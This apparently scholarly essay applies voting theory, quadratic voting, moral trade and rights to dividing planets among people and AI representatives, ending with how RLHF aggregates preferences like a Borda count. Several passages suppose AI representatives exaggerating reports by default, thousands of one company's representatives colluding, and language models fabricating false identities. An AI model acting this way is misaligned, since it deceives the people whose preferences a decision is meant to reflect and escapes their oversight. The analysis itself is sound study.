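Suppose Cora and Ben are dividing 1,000 planets, and each gets nothing without an agreement. Cora values her first planet at 100 points and each additional one at 0.1. Ben values each planet at 1 point. The product of their gains is largest when Cora gets one planet and Ben gets 999, because a second planet would raise her gain by only a tenth of a percent. Now suppose they wait until Cora already has her planet and would keep it without a deal. They bargain over the other 999. Each person's gain is now proportional to the number of planets they receive, so the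 Nash solution gives them about half each. Ben ends up with about 500 fewer planets than if they hadn't waited, even though neither person's values have changed.

People like Ben should therefore want to bargain early, and people like Cora should want to wait. Waiting may also change who has power and what would happen without an agreement, which could make either group better or worse off.

Another drawback of an early bargain is that it fixes people's shares before they have had time to reflect, and before the first voters have decided whether animals or digital minds should count. A society could partly address this by making the early shares provisional and reserving some planets for those it might later include.

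## Keeping reports honest

So far we have assumed that people report their real scores. Under addition, the fifty nearly indifferent people have a reason to lie. If they report 0 for S, 0 for M and 10 for Z instead of 5, 5 and 6, Z beats S by 510 to 490, as it did when they rescaled their scores. Each of them gains 1 point and each nature supporter loses 10. Nobody can spot the lie from the reports, because people who really hated wild planets would submit the same scores.

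Each exaggerated report cuts S's 430-point lead by 9 points, so 48 of the 50 would have to exaggerate to change the result. The nature supporters can't exaggerate in return, because they already give S the highest score and Z the lowest. If everyone stretches their scores as far as the scale allows, adding up the scores gives the same result as a majority vote between S and Z.

### Why rankings don't help

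Collecting rankings instead of scores leaves less room to exaggerate, but people can still lie, and each person's best ballot depends on how they expect others to vote. Borda's method picked S with 123 points to Z's 102. If the nearly indifferent people, who don't mind whether they get S or M, all claim to prefer M, S falls to 98 points, M rises to 100 and Z wins. If the nature supporters expect this, they can rank M first, and M wins with 149.

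Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that almost every voting rule has this problem. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings, allow any rankings, and let at least three options win. If nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship. Arrow's theorem covers rules that rank all the options, and Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, notes that a group often needs only a single winner. But this easier task leads to the same impossibility, and one can derive the second theorem from the first. With strict rankings, the argument runs roughly as follows:

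1. Suppose S wins, and one person then changes her ranking without moving S below anything it was above. S must still win. Suppose M won instead. If she preferred S to M before the change, she still does, so she would gain by submitting her old ranking. If she preferred M all along, she would have gained by submitting the new ranking from the start. In both cases lying pays.
2. To compare two options, move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep them in each person's order, and see which one wins. By step 1, how people rank the other options can't affect the result, so the comparison meets Arrow's independence condition.
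3. These comparisons together form a collective ranking that is transitive and meets the unanimity condition. By Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a single proof of both theorems. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) derives one theorem from the other in a form that a computer can check.

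Gibbard's 1973 result also covers procedures that collect scores or any other kind of input. If three or more outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, somebody's best action will sometimes depend on what others do. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and in a large group one person's lie rarely changes the outcome.

Using lotteries helps only a little. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, showed that any procedure that gives everyone a best strategy whatever the others do amounts to choosing at random between simpler procedures. In each of these, either only one person has any influence or only two outcomes are possible. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) reports that if the procedure must also be efficient and people have strict rankings, the only one left is to pick a dictator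 at random. It shows that even this fails once people may rank options equally. Collecting scores doesn't help either if the procedure must pick any option that everyone likes best, as Aanund Hylland found in 1980.

In the nature example, a random dictator never picks M. People have no reason to lie, but how much they care doesn't affect the odds of S or Z.

### Paying for votes

These theorems apply when people can have any preferences over the outcomes. If a system can charge people for influence, it can rely on nearly everyone preferring to pay less.

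Under quadratic voting, people buy votes for one of two options, and *v* votes cost *v*². Suppose a person gains *u* if her side wins, and each vote she buys raises its chance of winning by *p*. Her expected gain after paying is

*p* × *u* × *v* − *v*².

Each further vote is worth *p* × *u* to her, while its cost rises in proportion to the votes she already has, at a rate of 2*v*. She stops buying when the two are equal, at

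*v* = *p* × *u*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

Only a quadratic price, where *v* votes cost *v*², leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. At a flat price, anyone who values a vote at more than it costs buys as many as she can afford. If *v* votes cost *v*³, a person who cares ten times as much as another buys only 3.2 times as many.

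A nature supporter has 10 points at stake between S and Z, and a nearly indifferent person has 1. If people buy one vote per point, S gets 490 votes and Z gets 60, including the advocate's 10. A nearly indifferent person could still buy ten votes, as a passionate person would, but they would cost her 100 times as much as one vote.

Lalley and Weyl (2014) show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that *p* is not the same for everyone. If most people favour one side, they expect to win and buy few votes, so a single determined opponent could buy enough to reverse the result. The majority therefore has to buy just enough votes to deter all but the most extreme opponents. With *N* voters, the chance that such an extremist exists is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, and the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as *N* grows.

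Their proof assumes that people's values are independent draws from a distribution everybody knows, and that voters calculate correctly. In a vote among eight billion people, *p* is so small that hardly anyone could estimate it. If the nearly indifferent people overrated their influence more than 9.6 times as much as everyone else did, they would buy enough votes for Z to win.

### Paying for the harm to others

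An older mechanism doesn't require anyone to estimate *p*, and it works with any number of options. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them in money, and the system picks the option with the highest total. Each person then pays the amount by which her participation reduced the total value to everyone else.

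Reporting honestly is each person's best strategy here, whatever the others report. After paying, a person's net benefit is her own value for the chosen option plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus an amount she can't affect. If she reports honestly, the system picks the option that makes this sum as large as possible.

Suppose each point in the nature example is worth one dollar. Among the original hundred people, the result would stay the same if any one person left, so nobody pays. With six advocates and 45 nearly indifferent people, M beats S by 720 to 715. If any one advocate left, S would win by 715 to 711, so each advocate pays $4 for an outcome worth $9 more to her than S. In the original group, a nearly indifferent person would have to pay $431 to make Z win by herself, for a gain of $1.

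But the mechanism fails if people coordinate their lies. When all fifty nearly indifferent people report 0, 0 and 10, Z leads S by 20 points. Removing any one person changes that lead by at most 10, so no single person is decisive and each of them pays nothing.

Without a limit on what people can claim, two liars can change the outcome. If two of the fifty each report that Z is worth $1,000 to them and the other options are worth nothing, Z beats S by $2,298 to $730. Z would still win if only one of them had reported, so neither pays.

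Under quadratic voting, voters who collude can pay much less for the same number of votes, though they can't avoid paying altogether. One person pays 100 for ten votes, while ten people who cast one vote each pay 10 in total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) looks for deals in which the vote totals stay the same, nobody pays more and at least one person pays less.

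In one such deal, opponents agree to drop votes that would cancel each other out. In one paper's example, five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes, where a minus sign means a vote against. The total is 3 and the cost is 157. If they cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3 but the cost falls to 5. People can also trade votes across issues. If Ana casts four votes on one issue and one on another, and Ben does the reverse, each pays 17. If each moves one vote to their less important issue, both totals stay at 5 and each pays 13.

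The main defence is a secret ballot, because it stops partners in a deal from proving that they kept to it. Georgescu and colleagues also report Weyl's finding that a coalition has to be fairly large to do much damage. For California, they suggest the square root of the population, which is about 6,000 people. They think so many people would struggle to coordinate, but 6,000 AI representatives run by one company could do so easily.

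### Money or credits

Both mechanisms were designed for payment in money, which favours the rich. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to the nearly indifferent people as to everyone else, each of them buys ten votes instead of one, and Z wins by 510 to 490. The rising price reduces this advantage, since ten times the votes cost 100 times the money, but doesn't remove it. Quadratic voting can return the money by dividing each person's payment among the others, which compensates the losers without changing who won.

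The alternative is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes, so wealth has no direct effect. But if there is only one issue, people have no reason to save credits, so everyone spends them all. With 100 credits each, everyone buys ten votes, and Z again wins by 510 to 490. Georgescu and colleagues make the same point with a budget of one credit, which turns quadratic voting into one person, one vote.

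Credits work better when people have something else to spend them on. Suppose there is a second question on which each nearly indifferent person has 10 points at stake and everyone else has 1, and each person gets 101 credits. If a vote is equally likely to matter on both questions, each person does best to buy ten votes on the question they care about more and one on the other. S then beats Z by 490 votes to 60, as it did with money.

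These votes still show only how a person weighs her own concerns against each other. Somebody with 10 points at stake on each question buys 7.1 votes on each, and so does somebody with 1 point at stake on each. Like variance voting, a shared budget treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall.

Credits seem better than money for a deep democracy. Money would give control of the future to whoever is rich when the system starts. Credits give the same influence to people who care a lot and people who care little, which is unfair, but the unfairness doesn't grow with wealth. A long list of questions also reduces it for people who care more about some questions than others.

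### Five years of quadratic voting in Colorado

The best-known political trial of quadratic voting took place in Colorado, where legislators have a small sum each year for bills outside the main budget. In 2018, each Democrat in the state's House could vote for 15 bills, which produced a long list of bills with roughly equal support. The next year they tried quadratic voting with credits. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that more than 100 bills costing over $120 million were competing for $40 million.

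According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers got 100 tokens each to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all their tokens on one bill, and many spread them thinly, since a first vote took only one token. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin. Chris Hansen, the representative who led the trial, thought the results showed more clearly what his colleagues cared about.

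The Colorado Sun also found reasons for caution. Party leaders funded some bills that had ranked low, such as an overhaul of sales-tax collection. Two major proposals, including one to legalise sports betting, got few votes, and Hansen believed members had saved their tokens because they expected those proposals to get money anyway. So a proposal can get a low total even when people care about it, because they see no need to vote for it. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and one of their leaders thought this gave a similar result with less trouble.

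RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* reports later uses of quadratic voting, but the foundation supplied the software and promotes the method, so it is not a neutral source. In 2020, a task force of ten public and private agencies used the method on 19 proposals and found strong support for a new behavioural health agency, which the governor endorsed. In 2021, Democrats in both chambers used it for more than 80 bills and $50 million. Senate Republicans joined in 2022, and the Democrats used it again in 2023.

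In January 2024, the Denver District Court ruled in *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* that the anonymous polls broke Colorado's open-meetings law. RadicalxChange had added up the votes and destroyed the individual records, so the public couldn't see what their representatives had supported. The judge banned quadratic voting in its current form but called it a useful and lawful tool if legislators use it openly. That April, House Democrats replaced it with another process, as Goodland reported in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*.

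Five years of use show that busy people can understand the method and find it helpful, but not that it made anyone more honest, because nobody knew the legislators' real preferences and the results were only advisory. In a better-designed 2017 experiment, David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to a quadratic survey or an ordinary rating scale. They found initial evidence that the quadratic survey gave a clearer measure of what the most motivated people wanted. But respondents had little reason to lie, since the survey didn't decide anything.

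The Colorado ruling also reveals a conflict in having AI representatives vote. Citizens need secrecy so that nobody can buy or force their votes, while legislators have to vote openly so that citizens can hold them to account. An AI representative has one user, who must be able to check how it voted. But if she can also prove this to others, she can sell the vote. Cryptographers have designed elections in which voters can confirm that their ballot was counted without being able to prove what was on it, and Georgescu and colleagues mention a version for quadratic voting.

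### Representatives with orders to win

People might not have to lie themselves if their AI representatives bargain for them. In the model by Chen and colleagues, people choose how much to tell their representatives but never lie to them. In their example, Alice, who is 80 percent introverted, and Bob, who is 70 percent extroverted, are choosing a weekend activity. On a scale where 100 is the most introverted activity, their ideal points are 80 and 30. The group's decision is the average of what the representatives report, so it is 55 if both reports are fully accurate.

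Suppose each user can instead order their representative to get the best possible result. Alice's representative then reports 100 and Bob's reports 0, so the result is 50. It would also be 50 if Bob's ideal point were 10, so the group has lost the information the representatives were supposed to provide. Alice and Bob can be honest with their own representatives, because the representatives exaggerate for them.

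A ban on exaggeration would be hard to enforce fairly. When a nature supporter in the earlier example honestly gives S a 10, her representative reports 8.7, because representatives pull scores towards the average. She would have to claim 12.6 for her representative to report 10. Her exaggeration would correct an error, but to others it would look the same as an attempt to gain influence.

The joint lie at the start of this section required 48 people to cooperate. If the fifty nearly indifferent people all use the same company's representatives, and the company advertises that its representatives get better results, a single default setting would be enough to produce the same lie, and the users might not know about it.

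One remedy is for representatives to report people's values neutrally, as a census taker would, and leave the decision to a public rule. But people would then have to trust a representative that, unlike a lawyer, won't take their side. They would probably accept this only if they could verify that everyone else's representative was equally neutral.

### If an AI reads values directly

Suppose an AGI could learn what people value without asking them. If it inferred their values from their behaviour, the nearly indifferent people could pretend to care more than they do, for example by marching against wild planets or giving money to stop them. Pretending for years would take a lot of effort and money, so it would work a little like charging people for influence.

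Even if nobody could fool the AI, people could gain by changing what they value. If the fifty people taught themselves to hate wild planets, their scores of 0, 0 and 10 would be sincere, and Z would win by 510 to 490. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a similar case in 1981. His character Louis deliberately acquires expensive tastes, and a society that wants everyone to be equally satisfied then has to give him more than others.

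People could gain influence by changing their values, and the changes that work depend on the rule. Caring more about everything helps under addition, caring about only one question helps under the 0-to-1 scale, and being hard to satisfy helps under the Nash product. Few people would change their own values for a tiny amount of influence, but parents, religious movements and companies that shape many people's values would have a much stronger reason to try. The makers of digital minds could choose the strength of those minds' preferences from the start.

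The system could count people's values as they were before anyone knew how values would be counted. This stops people from gaming the rule, but it also ignores everything they learn afterwards. The system could instead judge why people's values changed, but that is just as hard. A person who visits a slaughterhouse may come away caring ten times as much about animals, and she may have gone because she expected the visit to change her in this way. Even if an AI can read her motives, it is hard to say whether this is manipulation or moral growth.

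### One person with many names

Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to false identities because each person's first vote is the cheapest. In the version with money, the animal advocate would need 441 votes to make Z win. Buying them under her own name would cost 194,481, but buying one vote under each of 441 names would cost 441. In the version with credits, each false name gets a new budget. If the hundred people vote on a single question, the nature supporters need only three false names to win by 52 to 51.

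AI makes it easier to invent people, since a language model can give each one a life story and answer the interview questions. The usual safeguard is to check that a real person is behind every account. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person only one credential. This would stop the advocate from inventing 440 people, but she could still pay 440 real people to lend her their credentials. It also wouldn't affect a company that controls thousands of real users' representatives through its default settings.

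Another approach is to give less weight to support from people who are closely connected or vote alike. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes such changes to quadratic funding, a related formula for dividing subsidies between projects, and shows how to apply them to quadratic voting. But genuine communities also vote alike. In the nature example, the 49 supporters give identical scores, as 49 copies of one person would. If the system counted each set of scores only once, M would win with 23 points to 16 for Z and 15 for S. That might be a better compromise, but the 49 people would have no more influence than the single advocate, and anyone could gain influence by inventing a slightly different opinion.

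## Deciding what to settle collectively and what to leave to individuals and trade

Every rule so far makes a single decision for a hundred people. In his reply to John, Moorhouse suggested that many of these rules may be unnecessary, because trade already responds to people's wishes in fine detail. People pay more for what they want more, and nobody has to collect their scores. He would start with trade and then look for cases where voting or some other central process works better. Because trade gives rich people's wishes more weight, his alternative includes redistributing wealth, potentially a lot of it. John strongly agreed that trade is a good way to combine preferences in detail, particularly when people start out roughly equal.

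### Giving everyone a planet

Suppose each of the hundred people owns one of a hundred planets, a point is worth one dollar to everybody, and scores are proportional to the number of planets. Without trade, 49 planets become wild and 51 stay empty. Making the other 51 wild would be worth $5.10 to each nature supporter, or about $250 in total. It would cost each nearly indifferent person 51 cents and the animal advocate $5.10, or about $31 in total. The supporters could therefore compensate everyone in full by paying 63 cents each, and each would still gain more than $4. Z won the majority vote, but trade leads to S because most of the people who preferred Z will accept very little to give it up.

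The advocate gets her $5.10, but the animals get nothing. An equal division doesn't help her much, because she cares about what happens on other people's planets. If all the planets are wild, measures against suffering are worth $9 to her and cost the supporters $1 each, or $49 in all, so she can't offer them enough. If better technology cut the cost to 10 cents each, she could pay the total of $4.90 and still gain $4.10.

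Conservation groups already make deals of this kind. Pelc (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes how Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivian debt at a discount in 1987, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed.

In both versions of the example, full compensation leads to the same option as addition. At 10 cents each, M's total is 744 and S's is 740. Money is now the common scale, so the initial division of wealth matters as much as the weights did under addition.

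Deals are hard to arrange among a hundred people and impossible today among eight billion. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent delegates to find far more deals with very little effort, and they think superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break.

### Trading on moral differences

People can also exchange good deeds. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a lot, and both think the world is better for it.

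Moral trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns on gun control, hers against it and his for it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. Ord shows that this can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. To Rebecca, the two campaign donations together are then worth the same as $500 for her side, so she gains from the trade if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

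The main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't eating meat in secret, and checks or a deposit he loses if he cheats can help. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which no contract can guarantee and Paul may not know himself. People might even start doing harm so that others will pay them to stop. For example, a nature supporter could announce plans for unmanaged planets only because she expects the advocate to buy her out, which comes close to extortion.

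Pelc tested whether Americans would accept such deals. He asked 2,244 people to imagine giving $100 to a political cause while somebody else gave $100 to the opposing one, then asked whether they would agree to redirect both donations to a charity they liked. About 86 percent agreed when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73 percent when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. In a second survey of 2,139 partisans, just before the 2024 election, 83 percent agreed. When the first group had to choose their main reservation, a quarter said they didn't trust the other person to keep the deal, and 16 percent said people shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs.

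The money was imaginary, and participants gave up little by agreeing because the donations would have cancelled out anyway. So the surveys show that most people don't object to moral trade in principle, but they don't show that a nature supporter would accept M in return for something else.

### Values that can share the same resources

The gains from trade depend on how far the same resources can satisfy different people's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a future close to common sense, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both groups get almost everything they want.

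Sometimes the two sides don't need to divide anything. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls half the resources, and value is proportional to resources. A hybrid is then better for both groups than keeping their own halves if it gives each more than 50% of what it would get from controlling everything. For the advocate and the nature supporters, M is a hybrid that gives each side 90%.

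But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that trade helps much between people who always want more resources and who consider only a very specific use of them close to the best. For such people, a hybrid has an *h* near zero. Trade can help even less when their values are similar. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and no activity serves both. Either could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

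This weakens John's power-law argument, which relied on trade to make a small share worth much more. For people with such views, the factor *g* from that argument would be close to 1, so their initial share determines most of what they get. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect growing wealth to make these views more common. They roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, about one in a hundred of those who always want more will have them.

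### What trade can't settle

Suppose there were ten animal advocates instead of one. M would be worth $90 to them and cost the supporters $49, so everyone could gain from a deal. But any nine advocates could pay for it without the tenth, so each would prefer to let the others pay. If too many hold back, the deal fails. Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and the treatment of animals on distant planets is a public good for everybody who cares about it. Contracts that take effect only if enough people sign would help, but people could still understate what M is worth to them.

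Deals can also hurt people who aren't part of them. Converting a single planet from S to M is worth 9 cents to the original advocate and costs each nature supporter 1 cent. If the advocate pays the planet's owner 5 cents, the owner gains 4 cents and the other 48 supporters together lose 48 cents. If all 49 supporters sell, each receives 5 cents but loses 49 cents. The advocate pays $2.45 for a change worth $4.41 to her, and the supporters get an outcome they would have refused as a group. Ord thinks such side effects are unlikely to outweigh the benefits of moral trade, since many outsiders will welcome any given deal. This argument is weaker when the outsiders share the sellers' values. The supporters could ban separate sales, but the ban would itself be a collective decision.

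Trade also leaves out anyone who owns nothing. Wild animals can't pay anyone to reduce their suffering, and people who haven't been born can't pay anyone to leave planets for them. Redistribution can't help them unless somebody holds property on their behalf.

Redistribution is itself a collective decision, so it raises many of the questions it was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide who gets a share, whether each copy of a digital mind gets one, and what happens to children born after the division. An equal division may also not last, because if human labour loses its economic value, people who sell or lose their share can't earn another.

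I think Moorhouse is right that we should rely heavily on trade to combine preferences. But we still need a collective process to set the shares, pay for public goods and protect outsiders.

### Rights as limits on what others can decide

Some questions shouldn't be settled by a vote or a market. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim. If the town votes on everything built there, the Muslims probably can't build a mosque, even on land they buy. Counting how strongly people feel might not change the result. In a town of 1,000, if each Catholic loses 1 point from the mosque and each Muslim gains 7, the Catholics' total loss of 800 points outweighs the Muslims' total gain of 700.

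A right to build a place of worship would mean the question is no longer decided collectively. Rights also avoid a difficulty with laundering preferences. The Catholics' wishes about the mosque wouldn't count whatever their motive, so nobody would have to decide whether they object out of malice or out of concern for their neighbours' souls.

But rights conflict with the unanimity condition. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that no rule can accept every set of preferences, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide one personal question. That question can be as minor as the colour of your own walls, which you would get to choose even if most people wanted them white.

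Econlib, an online economics library, retells the standard example. Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
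| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, it should be Prude's, so nobody reading it ranks higher.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, it should be Lewd's, so Lewd reading it ranks higher.
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by unanimity that ranks higher.

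Together these form a cycle. If both simply exercise their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather that Prude did.

A contract seems to solve this. Prude promises to read the book, Lewd promises not to, and both get an outcome they prefer. This is a moral trade, and its supporters say that a right to decide something includes the right to bargain it away. Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* traces the dispute over the theorem from the 1970s to a 1996 exchange between Sen, James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller. Buchanan argued that a right gives people control over their own actions, not a choice between complete states of society, and that Sen had therefore described rights wrongly.

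Even so, a contract may not settle the matter. Someone who values liberty might not want to make others read a book they hate, even if he would enjoy the result. Both men would also be tempted to cheat, since Prude could stare at the pages without reading and Lewd could borrow another copy. Enforcing the deal would require monitoring what people read in private. An AGI might do that easily, which would make the contract more practical but also make the loss of liberty worse.

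Contracts can therefore reconcile rights with unanimity when people really want to make them, but a liberal society has reason to leave some contracts unenforced. It can also accept an occasional outcome that everyone would change, especially if they dislike it because of how they want someone else to live.

The nature example is harder to settle by appealing to rights. If a planet's owner has a right to fill it with wild ecosystems, the advocate has no more say over that than over the colour of the owner's walls. But if wild animals have rights of their own, what happens on the planet isn't a private matter. Whoever draws the boundary between private and collective decisions therefore has to decide first whether animals have rights.

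### One question at a time, or everything at once

John prefers a single bargain that covers every issue to a separate decision on each one. To see why, suppose the hundred people start with empty planets and must also decide whether to build cities on the Moon. The table shows what each person would gain or lose.

| | People | M instead of Z | Cities on the Moon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocate | 1 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
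| Nature supporters (each) | 49 | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Nearly indifferent (each) | 50 | −1 | +3 | +2 |

If every change needs everyone's consent, neither change can happen alone, but everyone gains from doing both. S can't replace M in the package, because the advocate would then lose 7 points overall. M has lost under most of the rules so far, but it wins here because the supporters can offer something in return.

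Under separate majority votes, the cities pass by 51 to 49 and M fails by 51 to 49, so the nature supporters lose both times. The other 51 people each get 3 points from the separate votes and would get only 2 from the package, so they have no reason to accept it. Bundling issues helps a minority only if the majority needs its consent.

Bundling also works only if people care most about different things. Pelc argues that if each person cared about a single issue that mattered to nobody else, frictionless trade could satisfy everyone as fully as complete agreement would. Political polarisation makes trade harder, because people who disagree about one issue increasingly disagree about all the others too, so neither side can easily give up anything the other wants.

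Voters may also dislike the practice. Before offering the deals in his first survey, Pelc gave some participants a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal. The explanation made them significantly less willing to accept the deals. He suggests that the comparison reminded people of their reservations about moral compromise.

A single bargain over everything would require people to foresee every question that might matter, and they could invent demands just to trade them away. Bundling related decisions for a limited period, as a legislature does with a budget, would keep much of the benefit of a single bargain without settling everything at once.

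### A fair share of many decisions

An AGI would apply the same rule to millions of decisions, so a minority only slightly smaller than the majority could lose every time. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for a fixed rule that avoids this. In their model, each option has measurable features, such as how wild a planet is. Each person gives every feature a weight and ranks options by the weighted total. The society must choose one set of weights and use it for every decision.

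The usual method averages everyone's weights. Suppose 60 percent of people want more wildness and 40 percent want less, with weights of equal size. The average favours more wildness, so the collective ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options and with the minority on none.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. It treats each person's weights as an arrow θᵢ and chooses the collective arrow θ that minimises

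Σ αᵢ × (angle between θ and θᵢ)²,

where αᵢ is the share of people with those weights. They prove that, on average over many decisions, the resulting ranking agrees with each group on at least its share of all pairs of options. The proof assumes that the options' features vary equally in every direction.

In the example, the two groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 degrees from the minority's. The fraction of pairs on which two arrows differ is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so the mean matches the majority's arrow on 60 percent of pairs and the minority's on 40 percent.

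However, an arrow at 72 degrees gives most of its weight to a feature that neither group cares about. The minority gets its share largely because many of the comparisons depend on this irrelevant feature, much as if they were settled by a coin toss. If the groups care about unrelated things, their arrows are 90 degrees apart and the problem disappears. The angular mean then matches the two groups' preferences on 80 and 70 percent of pairs, almost the same percentages as the ordinary average gives.

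On three real datasets, Baharav and colleagues found that people mostly agreed and every rule they tested was proportional. When they selected subsets with more disagreement, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary average. A rule that adjusts its decisions as it goes did even better, but it doesn't use one fixed set of weights that people can inspect in advance.

The guarantee is rather weak for a deep democracy. It ensures agreement with the animal advocate on only 1 percent of comparisons, while a random ranking would agree with her on 50 percent. It also doesn't account for how much people care, because every arrow has the same length. And it counts a trivial comparison as much as a vital one, so a minority could get its full share of decisions about street names but lose the only decision about the planets.

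### Who enforces the rules

Equal shares, rights and contracts all need somebody to enforce them, so leaving more to trade doesn't remove the problem of central power. Moorhouse suspected that an all-controlling AI with a democratic target would be less legitimate than giving up control. I think he is right that a democratic target isn't enough. Citizens of a democracy can remove a government that misjudges what they want, but people under an AI that calculates their wishes can correct its errors only if it lets them, including errors in the baseline or scale its designers chose.

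Defenders of central power can reply that unregulated competition between people with armies of AIs would be worse. Moorhouse doubted this, because states usually prefer compromise to war, and criminal and civil law make smaller conflicts not worth fighting. But those laws work because each state has a near-monopoly on force within its borders. War may also become more attractive when machines do the fighting.

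Even peaceful competition could go badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that evolutionary forces might determine the long-term future without anyone choosing it. If whoever expands fastest ends up with most of the planets, for example, the future will reflect the values of people willing to give up everything else for speed.

A more limited authority could enforce property, rights and contracts without deciding what happens on each planet. That would leave people more freedom, but an authority strong enough to stop every private army could also take over. To guard against this, people need to be able to inspect it, divide its powers and replace it. Masley points out that ordinary people have political leverage today partly because the economy depends on their work, and that AI could erode this leverage. They are therefore in a better position to insist on these safeguards now than they will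 be after automation.

### Keeping decisions open

Being able to revise decisions matters for the same reason. People may change their minds, new groups may gain a say, and the designers may have made a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill list early lock-in among the things that could rule out a very good future even if later generations want one.

But revision makes bargains harder. In the Moon example, the nearly indifferent people accept M in return for the cities. If a majority can reopen the planets question once the cities exist, 51 people have a reason to vote for Z. The nature supporters would foresee this and refuse the deal.

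Victoria and Paul avoid this problem because either can end their arrangement at any time, which releases both. That works when both sides keep delivering a little at a time, but not when one side delivers everything at the start or when nobody can undo what the deal produced. The hundred people could imitate them by building one district on the Moon for every ten planets they settle, so that neither side gets far ahead.

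Settling the planets in stages also limits the damage from mistakes. If the people fill ten planets and later conclude that the animals there should have counted, they can decide differently about the other ninety. They might still have to care for the animals on the first ten, and staging would make the nature supporters wait longer for most of their wild planets.

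## Checking what an existing AI system aggregates

Companies that train chatbots already make most of these choices, because they tune each model on the judgements of many people who disagree. The usual training method combines these judgements with a familiar aggregation rule, though companies rarely describe this as a vote.

### How comparisons become a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

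1. People read a prompt and two answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Developers use these picks to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score called its reward.
3. They train the chatbot to give answers with higher rewards, while keeping it close to the model they started from.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of somebody preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is

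σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic curve. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed picks most likely. Since there is only one reward per answer, the model treats disagreement between people as noise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the values of a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's picks.

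When people really disagree, this method ranks answers by their Borda score, which here means how often an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes that developers know how many people prefer each answer to every other answer and can set every reward freely.

1. Take the best-fitting rewards. Moving one answer's reward slightly up or down can't improve the fit.
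2. This is true only if the win rate that the model predicts for that answer equals its actual win rate, so Borda(*y*) is the average of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over the rivals *z*.
3. That average rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and the reverse.

Suppose S, M and Z are three answers to a question about what to do with other planets. The hundred people in the nature example compare every pair and pick the answer they prefer, or toss a coin if they have no preference. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.32 for S, 0.03 for Z and −0.34 for M, and Borda's method ranks them in the same order. With these rewards, the model predicts that people pick S over Z 57 percent of the time, though only 49 percent prefer it. A single reward per answer can't match the results for every pair, so the fit matches each answer's overall win rate.

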